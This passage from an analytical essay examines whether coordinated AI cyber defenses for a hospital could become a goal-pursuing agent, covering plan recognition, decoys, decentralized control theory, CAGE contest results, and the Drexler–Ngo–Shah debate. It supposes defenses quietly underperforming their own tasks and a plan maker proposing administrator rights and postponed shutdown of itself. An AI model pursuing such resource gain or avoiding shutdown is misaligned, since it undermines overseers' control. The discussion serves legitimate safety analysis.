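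The system learns from a fixed set of data, and training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. The system can forecast the effects of its own answers, but those effects don't influence which version of the system training selects. Bengio and colleagues call this "consequence-invariant" training. It rules out rewards that could lead a forecaster to make the hospital more predictable to improve its score.

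A system might still turn out dangerous by accident, and the paper gives an upper bound on the chance of this:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among possible predictors that fit the training data equally well, and *C* is how much training could increase that share. To use invented numbers, if one in a million were dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be no more than 1 in 10,000. The paper argues that *R* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination. Both claims are plausible, but the bound is only as reliable as the estimates of *R* and *C*, and a hospital has no obvious way to measure either.

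Several of the paper's exclusions also matter for security. It assumes that nobody has chosen the training data with hostile intent, and it leaves deliberately misleading queries and interacting predictors for later work. A defense should expect misleading queries every day, and if each of the hospital's four defenses had its own predictor, those predictors would interact.

### The case for worrying anyway

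Predicting what an attacker will do doesn't always take much general ability, and some tools that do it are clearly not general agents. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that suggests which technique a group of attackers will probably use next, much as a film recommender suggests what a viewer will watch. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes another common tool, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a particular software flaw within a given period.

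These tools extrapolate from what attackers have done before. To anticipate the first attacker to combine a phone call, a supplier's bank details and a refrigerator, a system has to work out what is possible in the hospital and which of those possibilities would help him. It has to plan by searching through sequences of actions in several domains, and it has to plan better when the attacker is more inventive.

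A planner that can work out an attacker's plan can also plan for someone else, because the goal is an input in Ramírez and Geffner's method. If an engineer replaced "money in the caller's account" with "caller locked out" and listed the defenders' actions instead of the caller's, the same software would return a plan for the defense. The attack plans it produces are also a hazard, because anyone who copied them would have a current guide to attacking the hospital.

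Bengio's group acknowledges a similar route from prediction to action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answers, and feeding the results back in. The 2026 paper says that its guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the predictor as part of an agentic system. The predictor is meant to be used this way, with ordinary software around it supplying whatever agency the task needs, under explicit criteria that people can audit. *AI Safety* (2026), which places the predictor within a wider set of safeguards, gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the consequences, and a separate layer compares them with fixed safety limits before allowing the installation.

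Developers may not separate the parts so neatly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that recent systems increasingly blur the boundaries between predicting the world, simulating it and generating actions. The incident-response system mentioned above already uses language models both to identify an attacker's tactics and to write the defenders' next steps.

Good intent inference makes a general agent easier to build, but a hospital that has it doesn't necessarily have a general agent. The planner still needs someone to supply the goal, and it stops once it returns an answer. However, the hospital can no longer assume the system is unable to plan across domains, so its safeguards have to restrict who can set the planner's goals and what its output can trigger.

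### What the world-model theorem proves

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which sometimes comes up in this debate, proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long goals must have learned a model of its environment. This "world model" is a set of probabilities for what each action will lead to in each situation.

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of situations and fixed probabilities, which the agent can observe completely. Someone gives the agent goals that consist of up to *n* subgoals in order, sometimes with a choice between alternatives. Suppose the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Then its choices alone are enough to recover each probability *p* in the environment, with an error of at most

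√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a probability is one half, an agent that handles 51 subgoals with a δ of 0.1 reveals it to within about 0.11. With 5,001 subgoals, the error is at most about 0.011. An agent therefore needs a more accurate model to be competent over longer sequences.

The proof works like offering the agent a series of bets. For example, restarting a frozen server might work some unknown fraction of the time. The agent must choose between two tasks. The first succeeds if at most 20 of the next 50 restarts work, and the second succeeds if more than 20 do. The agent's first action signals its choice. A competent agent picks the easier task, which reveals which outcome is more likely. When the choice is repeated with other numbers in place of 20, the point at which the agent switches tasks gives a good estimate of how often a restart works.

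The researchers tested the idea in a small artificial environment with 20 situations and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can observe only in part, and showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough. The extension makes the result more relevant to security, where no defender observes everything.

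The theorem says that general agents contain world models, but it does not follow that anything containing a world model is a general agent. Richens and colleagues describe three quantities (a world model, a goal and a way of acting), any two of which determine the third to some extent. A planner uses a model and a goal to find a way of acting, plan recognition uses a model and observed actions to find a goal, and the theorem uses a goal and a way of acting to find the model. A model alone does not determine the other two, because a thief, a guard or a weather forecaster could use the same probabilities.

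They also prove that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action can be optimal while revealing nothing about these probabilities. A defense that blocks each bad login as it comes may therefore not need this kind of world model, but a system that handles long sequences across the hospital does.

The theorem is only partly reassuring, because the same paper points out that an accurate world model can be used to find good ways of pursuing any well-defined objective without further practice. For someone who already has such a model, adding a goal and a search procedure may take little work.

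### Decoys and probes

So far the system has only watched the intruder. It could learn more by acting and observing how he reacts. It could plant a decoy, which is a fake target, such as an invented supplier account that no employee has a reason to open. It could also use a probe, which is a deliberate change, such as closing off one route to see which other route he tries.

Suppose the probability of theft is 78% and the hospital has a decoy payment file, which a thief would open 80% of the time and a saboteur only 10%. If the caller opens it, the probability of theft rises to about 97%. If he ignores it, the probability falls to about 44%. A single well-chosen decoy can therefore reveal more about his goal than several more minutes of watching, provided he doesn't recognize it as a decoy.

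*LLMHoney* (2025) uses a language model to imitate a server, inventing plausible replies to whatever commands an intruder types. Its developers tested individual commands in a laboratory with no real attackers, so it isn't known how long the system would fool one. They expect skilled intruders to look for signs of a decoy, for example by timing the responses. An intruder who detects the decoy can also use it to mislead defenders about his intentions.

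Ordinary plan recognition assumes that the observer does not interfere. *Active Goal Recognition* (2019) drops that assumption and says that doing so requires integrating planning and recognition more deeply. The observer must now plan how to discover the other side's plan, so inference starts to overlap with choosing a response.

How far inferring an attacker's goal overlaps with a general agent's work depends on who chooses the action, and when. A decoy file that staff created last year works much like a sensor, because it sits in one place and sets off an alert when opened. A system that invents new probes during an attack makes decisions in the hospital's live systems. Closing off a route could also lock out a nurse, and a probe that startles the attacker might lead him to do his damage early.

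Gathering information can also conflict with protection. The longer the cooling stays off, the more the system might learn about what the caller wants, so a system scored only on how much it learns could score higher by leaving it off. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a safer arrangement for scientific research, in which the AI proposes experiments according to how much they would reduce uncertainty, another check screens out the harmful ones, and humans carry out the rest. A hospital could handle probes the same way if there were time to ask, or approve a short list beforehand if there were not.

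The choice of score also matters for decoys. The LLMHoney paper recommends measuring how long intruders stay engaged with the fake server. Measuring this is harmless and useful, but a system built to maximize it would never be finished, since an intruder could always stay a little longer.

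## Choosing a joint response, with and without a central planner

Even defenses that share a perfect picture of an attack still have to choose how to respond. Suppose the hospital's network and payments defenses read in the same entry that the caller has almost certainly taken over an employee's account and is after money. Each defense can block him now, by cutting off the account or stopping the payment, or it can hold off and watch long enough to trace who he is and where the money is going.

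### Two defenses and one decision

The values in this table are invented, and a higher number is better for the hospital.

| | Payments defense blocks | Payments defense watches |
|---|---|---|
| Network defense blocks | 6 | 0 |
| Network defense watches | 0 | 10 |

If both block, the hospital keeps its money but learns little about the caller. If both watch, it can identify him and then have the bank recall the payment. A mismatch wastes both actions. Cutting off the account but letting the payment through ends the trace just as the money leaves. Stopping the payment but leaving the account open warns the caller, who can move on to the cooling.

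The better action for one defense depends on what the other does. If the other defense will watch with probability *q*, watching is worth 10*q* on average and blocking is worth 6(1 − *q*), so watching is better only when *q* is above 37.5%. The shared picture of the caller contains nothing about *q*. Two defenses with identical information and the same aim can therefore still choose different actions, perhaps because one vendor built its product to be cautious and the other built its product for investigators. If each defense flipped a coin, the four outcomes would be equally likely and the average value would be 4.

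Under a fixed rule, both defenses always block, which guarantees 6 without any messages. A cross-domain planner, a component that chooses or directs responses in several domains together, can reach 10 by ordering both to watch.

In this simple version, a fixed rule to watch would also reach 10, so a planner helps only if the best response changes from case to case, as it often would. Watching is attractive because the bank can recall the payment afterward, which isn't always possible. Suppose recall is possible half the time, and when it isn't, the money is gone and the outcome if both watch is worth −10. Always watching now averages 0, while always blocking still gives 6. A planner that checks with the bank first gets 10 in half the cases and 6 in the rest, for an average of 8.

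A written rule could do the same by having both defenses watch if the bank can recall the payment and block otherwise. But both have to reach the same answer about the bank. If each checks separately and is right 95% of the time, they sometimes choose different responses, and the average drops to 7.2. Below about 87% accuracy, they would do better to always block. If they read one answer from the shared picture, also right 95% of the time, the average is 7.5, because they choose the same response even when the answer is wrong. So the shared picture can't determine the response, but it makes conditional rules more reliable.

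### Why it is hard to plan for separate defenses

A real attack takes many steps, and each defense observes a different part of it. The standard mathematical model for this is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). In this model, the hospital can be in any of a finite set of situations. At each step, every defense takes an action and receives its own observation. The combination of actions determines the probability of each possible next situation and the team's shared score.

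A local policy specifies what one defense does after every sequence of observations it might have received. A joint policy is a set of local policies, one for each defense. The mathematical question is whether any joint policy scores at least *K* points on average over *T* steps.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that this question is NEXP-complete for two or more defenses, a result that dates from 2000. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. No method can solve every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. A single controller with an incomplete view has an easier problem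 (PSPACE-complete), which takes at most exponential time. One that can observe everything needs only polynomial time.

Suppose each of two defenses picks one of two actions at each step and then receives one of two observations. Over ten steps, there are 1,023 points at which each defense may have to choose, so the pair has 2^2046 possible joint policies, a number with 616 digits. A single controller also has an enormous number of policies, but it can work backward from the last step and settle each choice separately. Two defenses can't do this because the payments defense's best action depends on what the network defense is about to do, which depends on observations the payments defense hasn't received.

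The proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which the problem is to determine whether tiles of a few types can cover a large grid while obeying rules about which types may be neighbors. In the Dec-POMDP version, two players in separate rooms each learn the position of one square and name a tile for it. They lose a point if their answers break the rules. To guarantee that they never lose a point, they must agree beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole grid. Picking the two squares from a 1,024 by 1,024 grid takes 40 steps in the model, so a short game can contain a puzzle with more than a million squares.

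Communication makes the general problem easier only if sending messages carries no penalty. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, added messages to the model and found that the problem stays NEXP-complete if messages may carry a penalty. If they carry none, no communication strategy beats having every agent share everything it has observed. The team can then be treated as a single controller that receives everyone's observations and chooses everyone's actions. This problem is PSPACE-complete, or solvable in polynomial time if the combined observations fully reveal the situation. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found useful special cases that can be solved in polynomial time, but adding communication did not change the worst-case difficulty of any class they considered.

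Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and without errors, and that all team members share the same goal and model of the world. Defenses with an up-to-date shared picture come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, although a hospital's four defenses may be made by four vendors with different ideas of a good result. In their proof, the team takes exactly the actions that the single controller would have taken, so spreading a controller over several machines doesn't by itself make its behavior safer.

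These are worst-case results about finding the best possible policy. A hospital can settle for a good policy, and its problem probably has more helpful structure than a tiling puzzle. So the theorems don't show that a hospital needs a central controller.

### Planning centrally and acting locally

The theorems are about how hard it is to find a joint policy, and following one is much easier. Bernstein and colleagues describe their subject as "centralized planning for distributed agents". A planner with a view of the whole hospital works out the policy beforehand and gives each defense its part. During an attack, each defense looks up its next action from its own observations. The planner need not be running then, or even be installed at the hospital, so central planning beforehand doesn't require a central agent during the attack.

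In the payments example, the joint policy is the one-line rule about the bank. Larger policies are harder to store. With ten possible observations at each step, a complete ten-step table has more than a billion entries for each defense. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) describes an alternative, a small controller that moves between a fixed number of internal states as observations arrive. Two states, "quiet" and "suspicious", might be enough for the storeroom. Training a neural network to approximate the policy also saves space, but makes it harder for people to check what the policy will do.

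The design-time planner still needs broad knowledge, since it has to model accounts, payments and refrigeration together. However, it has no access to the live systems, and staff can test its output before installing it. Whether such a planner has an open-ended goal is a separate question. Because the policy is computed in advance, its quality depends on the planner's model. If the model leaves out a kind of attack, the policy may still return an action, but nobody has worked out whether that action makes sense.

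### Competitions between joint policies

The CAGE challenges, simulated contests organized by a research program of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, test joint policies of this kind. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues explain in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that they designed the fourth challenge for teams of learning defenders because a single learning defender scales badly to a large network. Five defenders protect seven zones of a company network for 500 steps. Each observes only its own zones and may broadcast eight bits per step. The team shares one score, which starts at zero and falls when users can't work or the attacker disrupts an important service, so −130 is better than −180.

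Entries using hand-written rules took the top four places in *CAGE Challenge 4* (2024), which closed in May 2024. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the best learned entry, which came fifth. The simulator generates a new network layout for every run, and the organizers concluded that most of the other learned entries did badly because they couldn't adapt to the changing layouts.

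*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) reports that an earlier challenge with one defender favored hierarchical designs, in which one component picks the type of action and another fills in the details. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024), Singh, Rathbun and colleagues gave each of the five defenders such a hierarchy and compared it with simpler training methods.

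| How the team chose its actions | Standard attacker | Attacker set on disrupting the key service |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule picks the type of action, learned skills do the rest | −130 | −173 |
| Each defender trained on its own observations | −180 | −247 |
| Learned rule picks the type of action, learned skills do the rest | −182 | −279 |
| Training used a view of the whole network | −246 | −333 |

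No team in the table had a central planner at run time. Under the winning team's rule, a defender cleaned or restored a machine if it showed signs of malware, and otherwise investigated. Learned components then decided which machine to treat and how. About 27% of this team's recoveries were on clean machines, compared with 73% for the defenders that trained on their own observations alone. The team in the last row had the most central training. It did well during training but poorly in the tests. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the defenders' inability to use shared information once they had only their own observations.

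The ranking is less reliable than it looks. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the simulator and compared the fixed-rule team with KEEP, a learned defender that other researchers often use as a baseline. The fixed-rule team was ahead by 51 points, but 40 came from a one-point penalty for restoring a machine, which the challenge's published reward tables omit. Rice and colleagues also trained KEEP from scratch with three random seeds, and the final scores were −317, −219 and −190. Two of the three runs were still improving when training stopped, which may account for some of the spread. Even so, the 66-point gap between the second and fourth rows of the table could easily be due to luck in training.

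Fixed rules don't always do better than learned ones, either. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, an overview of six British defense research projects, reports that learned defenders beat rules written by human experts, and that teams of defenders beat single ones. Singh and colleagues also gave their defenders the option of blocking traffic between zones, which can stop an attacker but also cuts off users. They couldn't find a good fixed rule for when to block, so they had the defenders do it at random a quarter of the time when there was no malware to deal with. The fixed-rule team became unstable, and the learned rule did better. A rule with a sensible condition for blocking might have avoided this. But blocking traffic is the action with the most side effects in other zones, which suggests that the responses most in need of coordination are also the hardest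 to write rules for.

### When the attacker changes

Rice and colleagues also ran both teams against an attacker that had the same actions as the standard one but used them differently. It took full control of machines faster, returned to machines it already held, and spent more of its time doing damage. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116, and the fixed-rule team's fell from −136 to −843. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a more destructive attacker would lower any defense's score.

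To find out how much of the loss was avoidable, they added a supervisor, the closest thing in these experiments to a central coordinator. It could see the true state of the network, and whenever it found an infected machine, it ordered the responsible defender to restore it. Each defender received at most one order every 32 steps. Against the destructive attacker, these orders recovered 59% of KEEP's additional losses and 67% of the fixed-rule team's. Against the standard attacker, they improved KEEP's score by about 12 points and made no detectable difference to the fixed-rule team's. Central direction therefore helped most when the defenders' prepared policies were least suited to the attacker. The recovery figures are optimistic because no real coordinator would have perfect information.

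Those figures come from runs in which the supervisor waited until a defender was free before sending it an order. A restoration takes five steps, and the simulator silently discards any order sent to a busy defender. When the supervisor didn't check whether defenders were free, only 36% of its orders took effect on the fixed-rule team, and the share of losses recovered fell from 67% to 14%. A hospital's coordinator could fail in the same way if it sent the building defense an instruction and assumed the cooling was back on.

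The supervisor was also simple, with one rule, one type of order, and no search. A component can direct several defenses at run time and still be far from a general agent.

### Teams of language models

Large language models might cope better with unfamiliar attacks because they don't need training on a particular network. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) put teams of them into the fourth CAGE challenge and devised a use for the eight bits that defenders can broadcast. Five bits show which zones suspicious activity is coming from, two give the threat level in the sender's own zone, and one shows whether the sender is busy, which is the information Rice's supervisor needed. Together, the bits give the defenders a small shared picture.

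A team of trained defenders based on KEEP outscored a team of language models and was about 104 times faster, taking 45 seconds per experiment compared with 78 minutes. The comparison put the language models at a disadvantage because their prompts left out the scoring rules, on which the other team had trained. Each condition also had only two runs, and the language models were small ones from 2024 and early 2025, far less capable than today's. The speed difference is harder to dismiss, because a language model still has to generate an answer at every step, while a trained policy only has to look one up.

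*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested teams of up to five language-model agents on general tasks. The median speedup over a single agent was 1.36 when tasks were assigned beforehand, but 0.88, a slowdown, when the agents talked to one another and claimed tasks themselves. Assigning tasks beforehand is a simple form of central planning at design time, so this result favors joint policies over negotiation during the work.

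*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, using a single agent and four kinds of team. Adding agents helped little when a single agent already did well, and coordination overhead seemed to hurt performance on tasks that relied heavily on software tools. Errors spread further in teams without a central check on members' work, which is an argument for a central component that checks results instead of giving orders. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) varied how much a central planner delegated, from nothing to everything, and found that no setting was best across all the domains it covered.

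There is also a theoretical case for keeping specialists separate. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare one large model with *K* specialists and a router that sends each task to the right one. With *N* training examples, they estimate the ratio of the specialists' error to the single model's as roughly

*K* × *N*^(1/*D* − 1/*d*)

Here *D* is the number of dimensions in the whole problem and *d* is the number in the hardest specialist task. With four specialists, a million examples, *D* = 20 and *d* = 5, the specialists make about half as many errors. The derivation assumes that the router makes almost no mistakes and that every task belongs to one specialist. An attack through a cross-domain gap breaks the second assumption, because it doesn't belong to any of the four defenses.

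### Substitutes for a planner

If the prepared joint policy doesn't cover an attack, the hospital could run a cross-domain planner during the attack and let it direct all four defenses. Several arrangements avoid using such a planner or limit its role.

A playbook is a list of steps for a recognized type of incident, in effect a small joint policy written by hand. Rice and colleagues point out that companies already use playbooks that isolate or reinstall a machine as soon as a known warning sign appears, without waiting for anyone. In the caller's attack, if an account changes bank details and opens the building controls within an hour of a phone reset, a playbook could lock the account, hold the payment, and restart the cooling. Playbooks are fast, and people can read them and approve them in advance, but they take work to write and maintain. Four defenses with five alert levels each can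 produce 625 combinations, most of which will never get their own playbook. Two playbooks can also conflict, for example if one disconnects the finance server while the other is using it to recall a payment.

Bidding works more like a market. The system posts a task, such as "find out who changed these bank details", and the defense that can do it with the least disruption takes it. The hospital doesn't have to decide beforehand which defense does what, which helps if one is busy or broken. But messages take time, as the slow self-organizing teams of language models suggest, and an intruder who controls one defense could underbid the others and then do nothing. Bidding also works badly in the game at the start of this section. Watching is worth 10 or nothing depending on what the other defense does, so a bid for one action has no clear value. The defenses could bid on combinations of actions,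 but something would have to compare those bids and pick the best combination, which is a planner's job. Four defenses with three actions each have 81 combinations, and ten have 59,049.

With mutual vetoes, any defense can block a response that would harm its own domain. For example, the building defense could block a power cut to a floor where medicine is stored. Suppose a response needs the consent of three other defenses, each of which independently catches 70% of harmful responses. Together they stop 97% of them. But if each also mistakenly blocks 10% of good responses, 27% of good responses fail. A committee could tolerate that, but during an attack, doing nothing by default favors the attacker, who may also have taken control of a defense with a veto. Vetoes also can't produce a plan. In the game, they could prevent a mismatch only by leaving both defenses idle while the caller carries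 on.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* recommends having several AI systems compete to propose plans while others criticize them. People choose among the proposals, and specialized systems carry out the chosen one as separate tasks with fixed authority and resources. This keeps planning across domains but removes the planner's power to act. Proposers and critics might still collude or share the same blind spots. Drexler proposes giving them opposing roles, training them differently and restricting communication between them, and argued in 2019 that collusion among such systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. Those arguments are more convincing for deliberate collusion than for shared mistakes. If two critics each miss a fifth of the flaws in a plan and their errors are independent, only 4% get past both, but two copies of the same language model could easily miss the same fifth. The process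 also takes time, since the proposals, the criticism and a person's choice must all be completed in the time the attack allows.

Hardening removes the attack path, which leaves less to coordinate. The hospital could make the building controls unreachable from ordinary staff accounts, or hold every payment to a changed bank account for a day. The payment hold makes a mismatch less harmful, because the money hasn't left yet. If a mismatch is now worth 5 instead of 0, two defenses that choose by coin flip average 6.5 instead of 4, and the planner's advantage over them shrinks from 6 points to 3.5.

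AI can do some of the hardening as bounded tasks. In the final of an AI security contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, automated systems searched 54 million lines of code for planted flaws and patched them, with faster repairs scoring higher. But patches would not have stopped the hospital's caller, because he exploited a help desk worker's willingness to help, not a software flaw. Hardening against him means more checks for everyone, including employees who really have broken their phones.

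### A foreseen attack and a novel one

The hospital can now anticipate the caller's attack and prepare for it. Suppose a different attacker breaks into the company that services the cooling units. He uses its maintenance connection to turn off the cooling, then uses the company's real billing system to send an invoice for an emergency repair, with his own bank details on it. No employee's account shows any unusual activity. The building defense registers a contractor working on a faulty unit, and the payments defense receives an invoice from a known supplier for a fault that really happened.

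| Arrangement | The caller's attack (foreseen) | The contractor attack (novel) |
|---|---|---|
| Playbooks | Respond within seconds | Don't match, and the one for cooling faults may call the contractor |
| Bidding | Works, but more slowly | Doesn't start, because nobody has posted the right task |
| Mutual vetoes | Prevent a harmful response but supply none | May let the payment through, because the fault is real |
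| Competing proposals with critics | Work, but add delay for little benefit | Can assemble a new response if someone chooses in time |
| Hardening | Closes the path | Helps if a barrier happens to lie on the new path |

There is little reason to run a planner against the foreseen attack, since playbooks and hardening together cover it. Hardening may still work against the novel attack, and it doesn't require anyone to recognize the attack. Holding payments to new bank details for a day stops this invoice as well as the caller's change, although whoever introduced the hold was thinking only of the caller. But the hold doesn't restart the cooling or close the maintenance connection.

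Doing all of that requires working out that the contractor is the link and that the usual response to a cooling fault would now help the attacker. Of the arrangements in the table, only competing proposals do this reliably, by planning across domains during the attack. The planner's output can still be a short list of actions, such as closing the connection, holding the invoice and sending one of the hospital's own technicians to the storeroom.

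The hospital also needs a response while a person reads the list. It can use a fixed rule to block. When the shared picture shows a probable attack that no playbook matches, every defense stops the riskiest activity in its own domain. In the game, this secures the 6 but gives up the chance of 10, because a blocked attacker knows he has been noticed.

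## Whether the combined system comes to pursue an open-ended goal

The hospital needed a cross-domain planner to devise a new response to the contractor's attack, but neither the planner nor any other component so far needs an open-ended goal. The fusion system publishes an entry, the plan-recognition program ranks some motives, the planner returns a list, and each then stops. But the hospital would run them together continuously for years, and the combined system might pursue a goal that none of its parts has. Several AI safety researchers debated this possibility after Drexler published his report on AI services in 2019.

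### Drexler's case that services do not add up to an agent

A system can be rational without pursuing an open-ended goal. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximizing the average value of some score. People who worry about advanced AI often draw on this theorem when they assume that a system built from rational agents will behave like one large agent. In section 6 of his report, Drexler accepts the theorem but points out that its conditions are easy to meet. A system that never does anything meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because a single choice can't contradict another. A translation program can be perfectly rational in this sense without pursuing any goal beyond translating the current sentence.

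The theorem also doesn't carry over from the parts to the whole. There is no standard way to add up several agents' scores, and in many games rational players reach a result that all of them would exchange for another. The hospital's network and payments defenses, for example, could end up with 0 when 10 was available. Someone who inferred a single goal from that outcome would wrongly conclude that the hospital wanted its money to leave untraced.

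Drexler's more basic objection is that a group has a structure that a single agent lacks. A client can ask one service a question and ask a competing service to criticize the answer. Some services also can't make deals with one another. For example, a program that turns reports into an estimate and doesn't change between uses can't adjust its behavior to suit another program's purpose.

In Section 38, Drexler adds that broad competence usually consists of narrower competences and something to coordinate them, in AI systems as in companies. He cites a translation system whose managing component learned to send fragments of each sentence to a few of its thousands of small "expert" networks. The experts specialized during training without anyone assigning them subjects. He argues that giving a complex job to one opaque system reproduces this division of labor inside the system and hides it.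 This matters to the hospital mainly because staff can read the messages that pass between four defenses and a coordinator, but can't easily read what passes between the layers of one large network.

None of this rules out a combined system being an agent, and Drexler doesn't claim that it does. He says people could combine services to produce any agent behavior they wanted, up to that of a fully general agent. He also notes that evolution produced powerful agents from simpler systems, so unplanned emergence "must be a real concern". In Section 14.8, he warns specifically about coupled services, and the hospital proposes to couple its defenses. He calls for research on how to design services that stay stable and transparent, and on what an unintended agent would look like if one emerged.

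Four years later, in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler wrote that he meant the services model to add to concerns about agents, not to replace them. He added that dangerous superintelligent agents might arise fairly easily in a world of AI services, and that there may be no way to prevent this. He therefore claims less than critics sometimes think. Joining services can create an agent but doesn't automatically do so, and the useful question is under what conditions it does.

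### Ngo's overseer

Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several months of conversations with Drexler, was one of the first detailed replies to Drexler's proposal. Ngo broadly agrees that AI services will be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system can do everything. But he objects that making a service more powerful makes it harder to ensure that it is safe on its own, while using weaker services makes it harder to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent.

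The second half of the dilemma depends on whether complex tasks can be divided into separate pieces. Ngo uses his own essay as an example. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he revised as he went. He can't see how to split this work between a service that understands ideas and another that writes essays. He doesn't deny that a capable system could have parts, but he expects a system that learned its own internal organization to outperform one in which people specified what each part does and how the parts communicate. If people don't specify these things, the word "service" means little. One could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and together the lobes would still make a person with open-ended goals.

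Even if the hospital has plenty of capable, bounded modules, something still has to combine them when a new task comes up, and that takes a broad understanding of the world. Ngo calls this component an overseer. If the overseer is goal-directed, it can use the modules for its own goals, and their limits offer little protection. For example, the building defense restarts the cooling when it receives a valid order, and the payments defense likewise holds an invoice. Each order triggers one small, finite action, but neither module limits the combined effect of a thousand orders.

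Ngo also doubts that anyone could train an overseer in short episodes, the way developers train a system to translate a sentence, because the overseer would have to carry out and monitor long-term plans. He expects Drexler to answer that the overseer would consist of bounded services. In that case, he says, the real disagreement is about whether such an overseer could compete.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a long summary of Drexler's report, gave the same answer when he replied to Ngo, and agreed that the outcome depends on how well tasks decompose. He expects structured, modular systems to come first because they work with less data and computing power. But as data and computing power grow, he thinks a single system trained as a unit will overtake them on one task after another, while structured systems move on to harder tasks.

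In the simulated contest, a hand-written rule directing learned skills beat the most centrally trained team, which fits the early part of this account. The result is weak evidence about a whole hospital and even weaker evidence about future systems, but it does mean that a modular defense need not perform poorly today.

Modules can also merge gradually. A participant in the same discussion described several services that rely on one language model and send their errors back to it, so that it improves for all of them. The more services join in this shared training, the closer the network comes to being one system trained for one result. The hospital's combined system has no common score if four vendors each train one defense on a separate task. It gains one if an engineer later tunes all four defenses together to minimize the hospital's total losses over a year. Their assigned tasks might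 not change, but the payments defense could learn to perform its own task slightly worse whenever that reduced total losses, and the defenses could develop signals among themselves that no employee can interpret.

### A plan maker and a plan executor

Ngo's overseer would take a lot of work to build. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, asked why someone couldn't instead get a general agent by connecting a few existing services in some straightforward way.

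Shah answered with the example of a long task split between two services. A plan maker thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and a plan executor takes a plan in progress and carries out the next step. Each service has a bounded task, but together they could handle almost anything. Shah said the combination would still have no convergent instrumental goals, because he couldn't see where any long-term optimization would come from.

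Dai replied that it would come from the plan. Suppose somebody asks a service for a plan to cure cancer. The service stops after an hour, but the plan can cover decades, and it can include gathering resources or deceiving people who might interfere, if those steps make a cure more likely. Shah conceded that the instrumental goals had only moved "one level up", from the service to its plan. He still felt that this was a different and easier problem, partly because people are good at building things from parts they understand, but he admitted that he couldn't really say why.

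The same thing can happen in a hospital in a single evening. Suppose staff ask for the plan most likely to get an intruder out by morning. The figures are invented, and the last column deducts 5 points for every new permission and every change to the defense's own operation.

| Plan | Chance of success | Score after deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the account and reset the affected passwords | 90% | 90 |
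| The same, plus administrator rights for the defense on every machine | 94% | 89 |
| The same again, plus postponing tonight's maintenance shutdown of the defense | 95% | 85 |

A plan maker that considers only the chance of success returns the third plan, which includes gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The plan maker gains nothing from either. It finishes when it has written the plan, and it would return the same plan even if the hospital intended to delete the plan maker a minute later.

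This makes the philosophical objections to instrumental convergence less reassuring. *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in distinguishing, much as Thorstad does, between power being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it. Shah's construction pursues whatever is useful by design, because the plan maker writes it down and the executor carries it out. Neither component has other values, such as the respect for the law that restrains Thorstad, unless somebody puts them into the scoring.

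The last column of the table shows one way to include them. Drexler argues in section 8 that optimization reduces unwanted effects when the task is bounded and the scoring deducts points for resource use and side effects. With a deduction of 5 points, the first plan wins, and a better planner would be better at finding plans without extras. But at 3 points the second plan wins, and below 1 point the third does. If an attack were so severe that the first plan had only a 50% chance and the second had 80%, the second would beat the first despite a 5-point deduction, and many hospitals would welcome that result.

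Dai then asked what would stop someone from connecting the plan maker to an executor and both to the internet. Shah replied that such a system would still differ from the agent Drexler had in mind, because nobody had trained it as a unit and its aim would depend on what people asked the plan maker to do. That is true of a plan maker that waits for requests, but much less true if a timer resubmits the request "keep the hospital safe" from a configuration file every hour. If the plan maker also receives its notes from the previous hour, it can continue a plan for as long as the timer runs. Each call is bounded, but the loop keeps the system pursuing the same goal, and the person who wrote the loop may have thought they were only setting a schedule.

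### What inspecting the plan gains

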